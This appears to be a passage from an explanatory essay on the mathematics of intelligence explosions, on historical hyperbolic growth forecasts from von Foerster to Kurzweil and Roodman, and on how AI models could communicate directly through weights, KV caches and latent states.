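In a differential equation, every gain feeds back at once. In practice, somebody has to design, train and install each improved system before it can help with the next. Ord compares this to a microphone 30 metres from its loudspeaker. Sound takes about a tenth of a second to cross the gap, so the feedback howl rises in steps too short for most people to notice. In AI research, one pass around the loop can take months or years, a period Ord calls the generation time.

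If every generation takes the same time, a singularity is impossible, because only a finite number of generations can pass before any given date and each adds a finite amount. Suppose each generation adds A^2 to A, the kind of feedback that made the continuous curve infinite at year 4. A then grows double-exponentially, from 1 to 2, 6, 42 and 1,806, but never becomes infinite.

For generation times that can vary, Ord proves that a singularity requires two things:

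- The generation times, added together, have a finite sum.
- The gains, added together, have no upper limit.

Exceeding one condition can't make up for missing the other. Suppose the first generation takes a year, the second half a year, the third a third of a year, and so on. The total time grows without limit, though slowly, reaching about 14 years after a million generations. Now let each generation multiply A by 2^A. If A starts at 1, it is 2 after one year, then 8, then 2,048, and shortly after year 2 it has 620 digits. There is still no singularity, because only finitely many generations finish by any given date, and A is finite after each of them.

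If the nth generation instead takes 1/n^1.01 years, almost the same as before, the times add up to about 100.6 years. Suppose the nth generation adds only 1/n to A (1, then 1/2, then 1/3). After a million generations, which take more than 13 years, A has gained only about 14. A still reaches infinity, because its total gain has no upper limit and all the generations fit into 100.6 years. We can therefore infer little from a singularity about how fast a process grows over any period that people might care about.

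The theorem also shows why a minimum generation time rules out a singularity. Infinitely many generations of at least a month each would take infinitely many months. To see what remains, take the computers whose speed doubles after two years, one year, six months and so on, and suppose that no generation can take less than a month:

| Month | A if generation times keep halving | A with a one-month minimum |
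|---|---|---|
| 24 | 2 | 2 |
| 36 | 4 | 4 |
| 42 | 8 | 8 |
| 45 | 16 | 16 |
| 46.5 | 32 | 32 |
| 48 | infinite | 64 |
| 60 | no value | 262,144 |
| 72 | no value | about 1.07 billion |

The minimum has no effect until the sixth generation, which would otherwise take about three weeks. From then on, A doubles every month, which is ordinary exponential growth. After five years, A is 2^18, or about 262,000. If the generation time had stayed at two years, A would have been 4.

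Ord thinks there is very likely a minimum time for each round of improvement. An agent can rewrite the software around its own model in seconds, but that improves only a small part of the system, and the gains would soon run out if nothing else changed. Training a better model takes months, and developing the successor to today's chip-printing machines could take decades. AI might shorten these times a great deal, but not to zero.

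Long training runs would slow an intelligence explosion well before runs reached any minimum length. *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), a rough research note by Davidson, estimates the effect. If the first run lasts 100 days, retraining makes the explosion take about three times as long, and more than ten months unless the other assumptions are very extreme. If the first run lasts 30 days, the explosion takes about twice as long. Davidson's theoretical analysis assumes that runs become shorter as the explosion proceeds, which would eventually stop being true if runs had a minimum length.

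Li and colleagues reach a similar conclusion with a continuous model in which AI labour depends on the software from a fixed time earlier. Any fixed delay, however short, removes the singularity. With a three-month delay and the central estimates of Chan and colleagues, A is eventually squared about every 6.4 months. This is still faster than exponential growth, because each generation multiplies A by a larger factor than the last. In the table, each generation only doubles A, so growth with the minimum is exponential.

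The doubling time is easier to measure than the generation time, but it can't show whether a singularity is coming. The doubling time can shrink towards zero while the generation time stays the same, if each generation brings larger gains. Monthly growth of 10 per cent, then 20, then 30 wouldn't be a sign that growth will reach infinity either, since a process that continued this way would be finite at every date. Ord suggests that governments could require leading AI companies to report their generation times, especially for the main training of new models.

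### Infinity on one scale, 100 per cent on another

The shape of a growth curve also depends on how people measure ability. Chess programs, for example, have improved linearly on the usual Elo scale, which is logarithmic. Measured by their odds of beating a player of fixed strength, they have improved exponentially, and it isn't clear which description is better.

A singularity depends less on the choice of measure than exponential growth does. If A becomes infinite at year 4, so does its logarithm, and so does any other measure that grows without limit as A does. But a measure with an upper limit, such as a percentage score, cannot become infinite.

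Suppose a system gets 90 per cent of its tasks right, and its error rate falls by 2.5 percentage points a year. It gets 95 per cent right at year 2, 97.5 at year 3, 98.75 at year 3.5 and 100 at year 4. An engineer might instead measure the average number of tasks per failure. That number starts at 10 and reaches 20, 40 and 80 at those same times, following the hyperbola from the first example multiplied by ten. It becomes infinite at year 4, but this means only that the system has stopped making mistakes on tasks of this kind.

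Ord uses the physicists' term "coordinate singularity" for an infinity that comes only from the choice of measure. Karl Schwarzschild's 1916 description of a black hole had one at the edge, and physicists took decades to establish that it was an artefact. METR's time horizon could produce a similar infinity in AI, because it resembles the time between failures. If the time horizon became infinite, AI could do the kinds of tasks in the test at any length with perfect reliability, but it might still lack creativity or the ability to keep learning. Efficiency has a similar weakness as a measure of intelligence, because even unlimited computing power might not help current systems with work whose quality no program can check.

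### From take-off to plateau

Ord sketches a course that an intelligence explosion could take if these limits applied. At first, human researchers drive progress, and ability grows exponentially at their pace. As AI takes over more of the work, the generation time falls towards the time machines need, so the growth rate climbs and ability grows faster than exponentially. Once the generation time can't fall any further, growth becomes exponential again, at a much higher rate. Finally, ability levels off as it approaches a ceiling, which makes the later part of the curve logistic.

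Exponential growth in this sketch requires each generation to improve ability by a constant factor, which Ord finds plausible but not certain. If there were a minimum generation time and each generation added only a constant amount, growth would eventually become linear.

The height of the ceiling is also unclear. Ord points out that an explosion could end at the best performance that silicon chips or neural networks allow, or when the system runs out of suitable training data. Either could happen much earlier than the end point writers often imagine, where intelligence itself reaches its limit in a mind that reasons perfectly. Two explosions that started from different AI systems might therefore end at very different levels.

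### What the infinities are good for

Ord is not sure that anybody working on these models expects an actual infinity, and Solomonoff certainly didn't. Solomonoff wrote that "infinity is a bit high", but that scientific capacity seemed very likely to grow at least a hundredfold in the 11 years before the date when the model reaches infinity. That increase would be extraordinary even if growth then stopped.

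Many economists have avoided the problem by choosing equations that can't reach infinity in finite time. Sandberg describes one model that requires knowledge to be finite at every future date and above zero at every past one. Among power-law equations, only exponential growth meets both conditions. He argues that a simple model doesn't need to hold for all time. The equations of gravity also contain infinities, and physicists still use them wherever they work. Sandberg thinks a growth model's plausibility depends mostly on how well it fits the past and present, not on what it does at the singularity.

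In the table, the hyperbola gives the right value at each doubling until month 46.5, when A has grown 32-fold, and then fails completely within six weeks. It would be a good model for nearly four years, but it could not be used to forecast year 5. Ord adds that a hyperbola might fit only a short period and still cover a huge range of ability, because so much of the growth happens near the end.

The models also help show which assumptions matter. Near the threshold, small changes turn an explosion into a slowdown, and even good measurements over a limited period aren't enough to determine which is under way. But growth can be dangerous without crossing the threshold for a singularity. In Ord's example, AI makes research ten times as fast without changing the shape of the curve, and society would have to absorb ten years of progress every year.

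## Reading a singularity off historical trends

Some forecasters estimate the date of a singularity from historical data, without modeling the self-improvement loop. They choose a quantity, such as world population, and a type of curve, then calculate the constants that bring the curve closest to the quantity's past values. If the curve is a hyperbola, one of these constants is the date on which it becomes infinite.

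If a quantity follows a plain hyperbola, two values are enough to calculate the date of its singularity, because one divided by the quantity falls in a straight line and reaches zero on that date. The world had about 1 billion people in 1804 and 2 billion in 1927, so one divided by the population in billions fell from 1 to 0.5 in 123 years. At that pace it reaches zero after another 123 years, in 2050. But the 1927 figure and the 1960 figure of 3.02 billion from the World Bank's *Population, Total for World* give a date of about 2025. Both calculations are correct, and the method provides no basis for choosing between the two pairs of years.

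People extrapolated this way long before anyone wrote about intelligent machines. Fisher and Severini (2025), in *Making AI Inevitable*, describe how the American historian Henry Adams generalized the doubling of coal output into a law of acceleration, which he then applied to human thought. In 1909 Adams expected progress to resemble "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest.

### Friday the 13th

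In November 1960, the physicist Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues at the University of Illinois, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot, published a paper in *Science* called "Doomsday: Friday, 13 November, A.D. 2026". They had gathered 24 estimates of world population, from the time of Christ to the 1950s, and found that this formula fitted them best:

N = 1.79 × 10^11 / (2026.87 − t)^0.99

N is the number of people and t is the year. The formula typically missed the estimates by about 7 per cent, a close fit for a formula with only three constants covering two thousand years of history.

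The fitted curve reaches an infinite population in late 2026, give or take five and a half years. The mathematical biologist Joel Cohen explains in *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026* (Gibbs, 2026) that the exact day was a joke, because 13 November was von Foerster's birthday.

The three researchers also offered a reason for the shape. In most species, crowding slows growth because individuals compete for food and space. But humans can communicate and cooperate, so a larger population might develop better technology and grow faster. On this view, people would never run out of food, and their descendants would be "squeezed to death" instead.

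The table compares the formula with UN figures from Infoplease's *Total Population of the World by Decade, 1950-2050*. For each year, the last column repeats the two-point calculation with the real population in that year and ten years earlier.

| Year | Formula (billions) | Real population (billions) | Formula ÷ real | Infinite date implied by the past ten years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.79 | 3.04 | 0.92 | 2013 |
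| 1970 | 3.28 | 3.71 | 0.88 | 2016 |
| 1980 | 3.97 | 4.45 | 0.89 | 2030 |
| 1990 | 5.03 | 5.28 | 0.95 | 2044 |
| 2000 | 6.88 | 6.08 | 1.13 | 2066 |
| 2010 | 10.9 | 6.96 | 1.57 | 2080 |
| 2020 | 26.6 | 7.79 | 3.41 | 2103 |

In October 2026, a month before the predicted end of the world, the 1960 formula gave a population of about 2 trillion people. The actual population was around 8.3 billion, according to DeGeurin (2026, *In 1960, scientists predicted the world would end on November 13, 2026*).

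Writers disagree about when the formula failed, mostly because they look at different things. The growth rate was the first to fall short. To stay on the curve, population had to grow each year by 0.99 divided by the number of years left, which is 1.55 per cent in 1963, 2.1 per cent in 1980 and 14 per cent in 2020. The actual rate was higher than this at first. It peaked at 2.12 per cent in 1963, according to the World Bank's *Population Growth for World*, and had fallen below 1 per cent by 2020, according to Our World in Data's *Global population growth peaked six decades ago*. It dropped below the required rate in the second half of the 1970s. *Global Population and Carrying Capacity in the Anthropocene* (2025) dates the divergence to the same period.

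By then the population was more than 10 per cent above the formula, and the curve did not catch up until the mid-1990s. So the forecast looked good for almost twenty years after growth had stopped following it. *Population Growth, Energy Use* (2018) describes a 1975 recalculation that gave 2026 again. In 1987 the systems scientist Stuart Umpleby published a follow-up titled "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule", which is listed on Umpleby's website. The title was true, but the date in the last column of the table was receding by about a year and a half for every year that passed.

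Growth slowed because people had fewer children. Cohen says that von Foerster "didn't allow for the possibility" that they might choose to. That is a fair criticism of the formula, but the paper ends by calling for a control mechanism, a "peoplo-stat", to bring the average family down to just over two children. Rocha, who had discussed the paper with von Foerster, says in *Prediction misses the point of von Foerster’s “doomsday” equation* (2026) that the paper was a tongue-in-cheek way to show how hopeless a fixed model is for a system that can regulate itself. The historian MacEachern, in *Dr. Doom and the Housewife* (2026), is less sure of von Foerster's intention. Von Foerster had trained as a magician, defended the paper with a straight face and never wrote about population again.

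### Other dates from the same history

The margin of five and a half years covers errors in the data and assumes that the formula is right and will stay right. Different data or a different exponent can move the date much further. Anders Johansen and Didier Sornette tried infinite dates of 2030, 2040 and 2050 on population figures up to 2000. Yakovenko (2025), in *The End of Hyperbolic Growth in Human Population and CO2 Emissions*, reports that the matching exponents were 0.88, 1.01 and 1.14, and that even the later two dates gave decent fits. On *End of the world in 2026?*, a web page where readers can adjust the constants, an infinite date around 2100 and an exponent of 1.17 give a reasonable fit. The effects of a later date and a larger exponent nearly cancel out over the years for which there are data.

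Von Foerster's team thought their date was robust. They calculated that Charlemagne could have predicted it to within 300 years from the evidence of his own time, Elizabeth I to within 110 and Napoleon to within 30. Yakovenko's fits to modern estimates don't support this. They show population following a much slower curve until about 1700, one that would have reached infinity in 3130. An Elizabethan who extended it would have missed the team's date by more than a thousand years. The speed of growth then roughly quadrupled, which moved the date to 2030. Yakovenko attributes this change to the Industrial Revolution and fossil fuels, and it could not have been predicted from the data before 1700.

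Yakovenko replaces the infinity with a peak of 8.23 billion people in 2030, after which population falls to 5.82 billion by 2062. The revised curve fits the record from 1700 to 2023 very well. Yet by October 2026 the world had already passed the peak value, with more than three years to go and the population still rising. (Yakovenko used World Bank figures, which run slightly below the UN's, so the miss may be smaller than it looks.)

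Adjusting a formula's constants can also hide its failure. *Hominid evolution* (2010) reports that no significant deviation from von Foerster's type of formula was clearly observable yet. The original formula was 57 per cent too high by then, but the paper uses a different constant and a later date.

### Kurzweil's law and his chart

Kurzweil extends the method from people to progress in general. Under the law of accelerating returns, which Kurzweil (2004) states in *What's Your Law?*, evolution uses the products of each stage to create the next, so the rate of progress rises exponentially. Evolution created humans, humans created technology, and humans now use that technology to create more technology. Kurzweil concedes that any single technology levels off in an S-curve, but a new one takes over each time. Fisher and Severini describe the result as a cascade of S-curves, each steeper than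 the last, and Kurzweil traces this cascade back to the Big Bang.

The main evidence is a chart in *The Singularity Is Near* that plots milestones such as the first life, the first mammals, writing, printing and the personal computer. The horizontal axis shows how long ago each one happened, and the vertical axis shows how long it took until the next. Both scales are logarithmic, and the points fall close to a straight line that slopes down towards the present.

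An obvious objection is that Kurzweil picked the milestones, and a different selection could produce a different line, for example by including every mass extinction or leaving out the telephone. Kurzweil responded with a second chart that used fifteen lists from other sources, including the *Encyclopaedia Britannica*, the American Museum of Natural History and the astronomer Carl Sagan. The milestones on these lists are scattered but follow much the same line.

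That is a good answer to the charge that Kurzweil bent the list to suit the theory, but it doesn't address a bias that all fifteen lists share. People living around the year 2000 drew up all of them. They knew far more about the last century than about any century of the Stone Age, and recent inventions naturally seemed important to them. Agreement between the lists can't reveal this bias, so detecting it would require lists from other centuries.

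Suppose a scholar in 1500 had known the modern dates for agriculture, writing, coinage, gunpowder, the printing press and the voyage of Columbus. The gaps between them are about 4,800, 2,600, 1,450, 600 and 42 years. On Kurzweil's axes, these gaps would also slope down towards the scholar's present, and the scholar could have concluded that history was about to reach its climax. This list is hand-picked too, but it took little effort to find.

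The straight line on such a chart comes largely from the choice of axes. If each milestone comes when half the time between the previous one and the present has passed, the points form a straight line. A milestone 1,000 years ago is followed by others 500, 250 and 125 years ago, and infinitely many more fit in before today. Taken literally, such a line puts the singularity at the chart's zero, the year its author was writing, not in 2045. The line also shows hyperbolic rather than exponential growth, because the rate of milestones rises in inverse proportion to the time left. Kurzweil says he doesn't expect hyperbolic growth.

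Kurzweil's figures for the pace of progress have the same ambiguity. In *Reinventing humanity*, he writes that progress in the twentieth century amounted to about 20 years at the rate of the year 2000. (In Edge's *The Singularity* the figure is 25, and it is hard to see how anyone would measure it.) The next 20 years' worth would take 14 years, and the 20 after that only seven. *Ray Kurzweil and the Singularity*, an appendix on the historian Michael Bess's website, keeps halving the interval to show that the idea is absurd. By the fifteenth round, after about 27 years, a century's worth of achievement takes roughly eight hours.

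If the halving continued forever, progress would become infinite in 2028. But Kurzweil also says that the rate doubles every decade, which is ordinary exponential growth and never becomes infinite. Under that rule, the first two instalments take 12.6 and 6.6 years, fairly close to his 14 and seven, and the third takes 4.5 years instead of 3.5. Bess's version is therefore a little unfair. Still, the first two intervals alone are not enough to tell whether Kurzweil was describing exponential growth or a curve that goes to infinity within a generation.

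*Reinventing humanity* also says that growth turns explosive "beyond the knee of the curve". An exponential has no knee, so this can't help to find the date either.

### Modis and the missing milestones

The physicist Theodore Modis compiled the milestone lists that Kurzweil used, and came to nearly the opposite conclusion. In 2002, Modis condensed them into 28 milestones and assumed they were equally important. Importance here means the complexity a milestone adds multiplied by the time until the next one, so a shorter gap implies a larger jump in complexity. An exponential curve fitted the jumps, but so did a logistic one. On the logistic curve, the world was already near its period of fastest change, after which change would slow down.

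The standard objection to any runaway trend is that it may be the early part of a logistic curve, which flattens as it nears a ceiling. This is very hard to refute from the trend alone. Suppose a quantity stands at 10 and would grow by 10 per cent a year if nothing held it back. With a ceiling of 1,000, it now grows by 9.9 per cent a year. With a ceiling of 10,000, it grows by 9.99 per cent. No historical record is accurate enough to reveal that difference, yet one forecast ends up ten times higher than the other. For the same reason, someone who says that the curve will bend can't work out the height of the ceiling from the early data.

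Kurzweil's cascade is meant to avoid this problem, because a new S-curve begins before the old one flattens. That happened in computing when transistors replaced vacuum tubes and integrated circuits replaced single transistors. But the cascade as a whole might also be an S-curve. A smooth past trend can't settle whether another technology will arrive in time, because that depends on physics and engineering.

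Modis's exponential and logistic curves made different predictions. In 2022, Modis pointed out that the exponential curve had predicted five new milestones since the original study, each comparable to the Internet or the sequencing of the human genome, and that none had occurred. The logistic curve predicted the next two milestones around 2033 and 2078.

ChatGPT came out at the end of 2022. In September 2026, as Li and colleagues note, OpenAI reported an AI-generated proof for the Navier–Stokes problem about the flow of fluids, and the Clay Mathematics Institute described the problem as apparently settled. If the next such list includes large language models as the 29th milestone, dated about 2022, Modis's logistic curve will have predicted that milestone about eleven years too late. The exponential curve will still have missed at least four of the five milestones it predicted. One milestone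 wouldn't vindicate either curve, though it would weaken Modis's claim that change has begun to slow. If historians treat the whole period from the first computers to superhuman machines as a single milestone, the number of new milestones will remain zero.

The dispute could go on indefinitely because no rule determines what counts as a milestone. Modis had good grounds in 2022 to say that the exponential forecast had failed by the standards of the chart that inspired it. But a test in which the judges choose the milestones afterwards is a poor way to decide between curves, whichever one it favours.

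### Twelve thousand years of the economy

Economists work with better-defined quantities and, in one case, have a better explanation. In 1993, Michael Kremer set out to explain why population had grown faster when there were more people. In his model, each person has some chance of having a useful idea that everyone can use, so more people produce more ideas. The resulting improvements in technology feed more people, so the growth rate rises in proportion to the population, which gives von Foerster's hyperbola.

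Kremer also tested the mechanism by comparing regions that rising seas cut off from each other at the end of the last ice age. If larger populations invent more, the larger regions should have ended up with better technology and denser populations. By about 1500 the order was as predicted, with the Old World first, followed by the Americas, Australia, Tasmania and finally tiny Flinders Island, where everyone had died out. Five regions make a small sample, and they also differed in climate, crops and animals that people could tame, but the comparison provides evidence that doesn't depend on the shape of the world population curve.

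The model also allows for the later slowdown in population growth, which happened even though people kept producing new ideas. Once technology grows faster than population, incomes rise, and people in rich societies tend to have fewer children.

In *Finite-time singularity in the dynamics of the world population*, Johansen and Sornette fitted population together with economic and financial series and concluded that the growth rates of both pointed to the same singularity, in 2052, plus or minus ten years. This agreement is weaker evidence than it sounds because the series are far from independent. World output is population multiplied by output per person, so a hyperbola in population tends to show up in output as well. *A Compact Mathematical Model of the World System Economic and Demographic Growth* (2012) finds an even steeper, squared hyperbola in world output between AD 1 and 1973, as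 expected if population and output per person both followed hyperbolas with the same singularity date.

Johansen and Sornette read the date as a transition to a new kind of behaviour, not as a moment of infinite wealth. They expected the transition to be smooth rather than sudden, and thought that humanity might already have entered it. This reading is sensible, but it makes the forecast hard to disprove, because falling birth rates since the 1960s and superhuman machines in 2050 would both count as the transition.

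David Roodman's 2020 study, "Modeling the Human Trajectory", is the most careful of the fits. Roodman estimated world output since 10,000 BC and used a model with random shocks, since plagues and wars disrupt smooth growth in real economies. The model gives a range of dates, and output becomes infinite by 2047 in half of its simulated futures. Roodman took the infinity as a sign that the economic system is unstable over the long run, not as a prediction.

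In the same year, Ben Garfinkel, then at the Future of Humanity Institute, asked in "Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?" whether the early data were reliable enough to support such conclusions. Nobody counted the world's population in 10,000 BC, and published estimates range from 1 million to 10 million. If there were 300 million people by the time of Christ, the average doubling time over those 10,000 years was about 1,200 years with the low estimate and 2,000 with the high one. This uncertainty is about as large as the acceleration a fit is supposed to detect.

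Garfinkel argued that, without reliable ancient data, a simpler account fits about as well, in which growth was slow for thousands of years until the Industrial Revolution sped it up. Unlike a hyperbola, a one-off change doesn't imply that growth will accelerate again by the same process. Yakovenko's fits give this account some support, because one hyperbola couldn't cover the whole period and the switch came around 1700. The fits also show some acceleration before then, but it depends on the estimates Garfinkel distrusts.

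### What a mechanism adds

A good hyperbolic fit can show that growth is accelerating. World population growth accelerated for at least two and a half centuries before the 1960s, and anybody who had assumed a constant growth rate in 1750 would have been badly wrong. The fit also gives a rough deadline, because a real quantity has to leave the curve before the date when the curve reaches infinity. In 1960, von Foerster's team could correctly have told their readers that population growth would change fundamentally within 66 years. They couldn't have known from the fit alone whether famine, war or contraception would cause the change.

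Going further requires knowing what produces the curve. In Kremer's loop, more people produce more ideas, and more ideas lead to more people. The second link broke when higher incomes stopped leading to larger families. A forecaster who understood this in the 1960s would have watched birth rates rather than total population, and could have abandoned the hyperbola some twenty years before the population crossed it.

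*When will androids outnumber humans?* (2026) derives von Foerster's hyperbola as an approximation to a model in which growth per person rises with population. The approximation holds only while this feedback is weak. The feedback is strong near the date when the hyperbola reaches infinity, so the approximation fails in the period a forecaster would need it for.

Chance adds further uncertainty, even when all of a model's constants are known. Li and colleagues let improvements arrive at random, at a rate that rises with ability. The uncertainty about the time remaining then shrinks only in proportion to that time, so a forecast that is uncertain by 30 per cent with ten years to go is still uncertain by 30 per cent with one year to go. If the strength of the feedback is unknown and might lie right at the threshold, the average waiting time is infinite, although the median is finite.

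Li and colleagues observe that hyperbolic growth is back "as a hypothesis about software". Higher incomes stopped leading people to have more children, but higher AI revenue might still lead to more AI researchers, because a company can spend it on chips to run them. That would restore Kremer's loop and make it much faster. We can't tell from the long historical series whether this will happen, because human researchers supplied the ideas in every year they cover.

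## How machines could communicate directly

Kremer's model assumes that everyone can use an idea as soon as one person has it. People can't share ideas nearly that quickly, because they have to explain them to each other in words. Many writers on the singularity expect machines to share ideas much faster.

The last pages of Vinge's 1993 essay give the best-known description of direct communication between machines. Vinge expected strongly superhuman minds to communicate "at variable bandwidths, including ones far higher than speech or written messages". Bandwidth is the amount of information that a channel carries per second. Such minds could also copy and merge "pieces of ego", so that a self might grow to tackle a hard problem and shrink for an easy one. Vinge wondered whether bandwidth could mark the border between self and others, so that two minds linked at a high enough bandwidth might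 count as one.

This puts sending a message and merging two minds on a single scale. In today's machines, they are different operations, and a faster link between two machines doesn't merge them.

### Four forms of communication

In direct communication, one machine sends another its internal data, the numbers it stores or computes, without first turning them into sentences. The table compares this with indirect communication.

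| Form | What the sender passes on | What the receiver needs | Can people read it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary language | Sentences | Knowledge of the language | Yes |
| Structured data | Text in fixed fields | Software that follows the same format | Yes, with practice |
| Internal states | Numbers computed while processing a text | The same model, or a trained converter | No |
| Weights | The model's stored numbers, or changes to them | The same design, and usually a common origin | No |

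Machines communicate directly only when they exchange internal states or weights. Turing expected machines to sharpen their wits by talking to each other, but they would have used ordinary language, which is indirect.

Structured data replaces a sentence such as "I'd like two seats to Oslo on Saturday" with labelled fields for the destination, the date and the number of seats. Two widely known standards are the Model Context Protocol, which Anthropic published in 2024 to connect models to tools, and Google's Agent2Agent protocol of 2025. *Cache-to-Cache* (Fu, Min and colleagues, 2025) classes both as text protocols, because one model still has to write the message piece by piece and another has to read it. It also considers fixed templates too rigid for open-ended collaboration.

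### Copies that pool what they learn

In *Advantages of Artificial Intelligences, Uploads, and Digital Minds*, Sotala (2012) listed ways a mind running on a computer could outdo a biological one. Several apply to groups of digital minds, which could copy themselves, cooperate perfectly, communicate better and transfer skills to each other.

Machines would have some of their advantage in communication even without a special channel. People misunderstand each other because they attach slightly different concepts to the same words. Two copies of one mind have nearly the same concepts, so they should misunderstand each other less than people do, even in plain English.

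Transferring skills is more ambitious. A mind that had mastered a skill could package it as a module and share it with all the others. A whole population might keep most of its skills in a few shared modules. This works only if a skill can be separated from the rest of the mind, and Sotala concedes that most of the advantages he lists depend on digital minds being easy to modify.

Current models only partly meet this condition. A model's knowledge of French is spread over many weights that also do other work, so nobody can extract it and insert it into another model. But developers can train a small set of additional weights for one task and load it into any copy of the same base model, which is fairly close to what Sotala had in mind.

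Geoffrey Hinton has made the most influential argument of this kind. In the abstract of his talk *Will Digital Intelligence Replace Biological Intelligence*, Hinton (2023) contrasts digital computers with brain-like analog hardware, in which knowledge depends on one machine's quirks and is lost when that machine stops working. A younger analog machine can learn from an older one only by mimicking its outputs, which Hinton calls "a slow and painful process". Thousands of identical digital models, by contrast, can each study a different dataset and share what they learn by averaging.

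Suppose a certain weight is 3.00 in two copies of a model. One copy trains on medical papers, which would raise the weight by 0.04, and the other trains on law reports, which would lower it by 0.02. The copies share these changes and apply the average, +0.01, so the weight becomes 3.01 in both. They update every other weight the same way. After enough rounds, each copy has learned from both sets of texts, although it trained on only one.

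Developers already train large models this way, by spreading the data over many chips and keeping the copies of the model synchronized. But the process Hinton describes happens mainly during training. Two finished agents working on different jobs don't normally use it.

Averaging also dilutes whatever only one copy has learned. If training on a useful fact would raise a weight by 0.04 in one copy out of a thousand, and the weight stays the same in the rest, the average change is 0.00004. Developers can compensate with larger steps or by showing the fact more often, but pooling weights does not guarantee that the group retains everything each copy learned.

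Models with different designs can still learn from each other by imitation. Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015), in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*, trained a single model to hold what a whole group of models had learned. In distillation, a student model learns to match the full set of probabilities that a teacher model gives to the possible answers. The student learns more from seeing that a handwritten digit is probably a 7 but might be a 1 than from seeing only the answer 7. Distillation is the machine version of the slow education that Hinton describes, though a machine can get through millions of examples in a day.

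### Forty seconds or 13,000 years

The gap between the two kinds of learner looks enormous when measured in bits. Christophe Coupé and colleagues found in 2019 that human speech carries about 39 bits per second in all 17 languages they studied. CNRS's *Similar information rates across languages, despite divergent speech rates* explains that the rates are similar because people speak denser languages more slowly. Some languages carry about 5 bits per syllable, which is like a choice among 32 possible syllables, at nearly eight syllables per second, while others carry as many as 8 bits per syllable at about five syllables per second.

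A model with a trillion 16-bit weights takes up 16 trillion bits. A 400-gigabit data-centre link carries that in 40 seconds. Speech, at 39 bits per second, would take 13,000 years. Hinton uses a lower figure in an interview excerpt, CEOInterviews' *Geoffrey Hinton on digital AI advantage*, where copies with a trillion connections exchange on the order of a trillion bits. Conveying that much by speech would still take over 800 years.

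The arithmetic is correct, but the figure for speech counts only what a listener couldn't have predicted, while the figure for weights counts storage space. Developers can often compress weights to 4 bits each with little loss of ability, which alone cuts the 13,000 years to about 3,250. The remaining bits still include a great deal that the receiver already has, which doesn't need to be sent.

Copying a model's weights is also a poor way to send a specific message. Saying that a meeting has moved to Tuesday takes about two seconds, while sending the whole file of weights takes 40. The file would overwrite the receiver's own weights. If a model trained on tax law sent all its weights to one trained on database repair, the second model would become another tax expert and lose its ability to repair databases.

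Merging two models is supposed to keep what both know, but it works only if their weights correspond. Suppose that unit 1 responds to cats and unit 2 to dogs in one model, and that the two are reversed in a separately trained model of the same design. If the models are averaged, both units respond half to cats and half to dogs, so the merged model can't tell the animals apart. *See What I See, Know What I Think* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) notes that copies of one model share a system of internal representations, but that separately trained models may not, even if they have the same architecture. Researchers can sometimes reorder the units before averaging, but if one model has 36 layers and the other has 48, the layers can't be matched one to one.

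In practice, then, a company can pool the learning of its own copies, but it can't average its model with a competitor's.

### How a model passes on its internal state

Latent communication falls between sending a sentence and sending a complete copy. A model passes on some of the numbers it computes while it works. Following a text through the model shows which numbers it can pass on.

As *Beyond tokens* (2026) defines the terms, a language model turns each short piece of text, or token, into a list of numbers called an embedding, then passes the embedding through a stack of layers. Each layer outputs a new list, called a hidden state. The model uses the last hidden state to calculate a probability for every possible next token, then picks one.

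When a language model picks a token, it discards information about the alternatives. If it gives "doctor" a probability of 55 per cent and "nurse" 45 per cent, then picks "doctor", the reader can't tell that "nurse" was almost as likely. *Task-Oriented Key-Layer KV Communication for Efficient Latent Multi-Agent Collaboration* (2026) describes an early method called CIPHER, which instead sends an average of the possible tokens' embeddings, weighted by their probabilities. The receiver then gets a blend of "doctor" and "nurse" in roughly those proportions, which no English word expresses.

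Most newer systems send the key-value cache, or KV cache. At every layer, the model computes two lists of numbers for each token, a key and a value. The model uses the key to calculate how much weight the token gets when it processes later tokens, and the value is the information that gets weighted. If two earlier tokens have values of 10 and 20, and weights of 90 and 10 per cent, the current token receives their weighted average, 11. The model stores the keys and values so that it doesn't have to recompute them for each new token.

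*Agent Primitives* (2026) assumes that a model's next output depends on the stored keys and values, not on the text they came from, so the cache can serve as a message. If software joins agent A's cache to agent B's and renumbers the positions, B continues as if it had processed A's text itself. The keys and values have the same meaning for both agents only if both run the same model, so the paper's experiments use one model throughout.

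These messages are very large. Qwen3-4B, a small open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba that appears in many of these experiments, caches 73,728 numbers for every token. At 16 bits each, that makes about 1.2 million bits, while identifying the token takes only 18. Sending the cache can still be faster than communicating in English, because writing the text is the slow part. A 400-gigabit link carries the cache of a thousand tokens in about three milliseconds, but a model has to generate a thousand tokens of text one after another, however fast the link is.

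### Does the receiver use what it gets?

Fu and colleagues connected different models in pairs. Both models read the same question, and a small network called a fuser converts the sender's cache into the receiver's format and adds it to the receiver's own. Training changes only the fuser. Across four sets of multiple-choice questions, the receiver scored on average about 3 to 5 percentage points higher than when the sender gave it a written analysis. The method was also about two and a half times as fast. In one breakdown, the sender took 1.3 seconds to write its analysis, while fusing the caches took 0.09 seconds.

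A comparison within the same study suggests that little of the gain came from the other model's knowledge. On a set of science questions, the smallest Qwen3 model scored 39.2 per cent alone and 52.6 with a different model's cache. But it scored 45.8 after ordinary extra training with no partner, and 50.6 with a fuser that connected it to a copy of itself, only 2 points less than with the different model.

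*Latent Collaboration in Multi-Agent Systems* (Zou, Qiu and colleagues, 2025) goes further, describing a system called LatentMAS that uses text only for the final answer. The system gives copies of one model different roles, such as planner, critic, refiner and solver. At each reasoning step, a copy feeds its last hidden state back in as the next input instead of choosing a word. When it finishes, it passes its cache to the next copy. The method needs no training.

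Zou and colleagues report that teams of agents communicating directly were 14.6 per cent more accurate than a single model, averaged over tests in mathematics, science, common sense and programming. Most of that gain came from using a team. Compared with the same teams using text, the average gain was 2.8 per cent when the agents worked in sequence and 4.6 per cent when a summariser combined the work of several specialists. On some tests the text teams did slightly better. The difference in speed was much clearer, with direct communication about four times as fast as text. Even so, the measured advantage is modest compared with the paper's theoretical analysis, in which a step of latent thought can be hundreds of times as efficient as a token of text.

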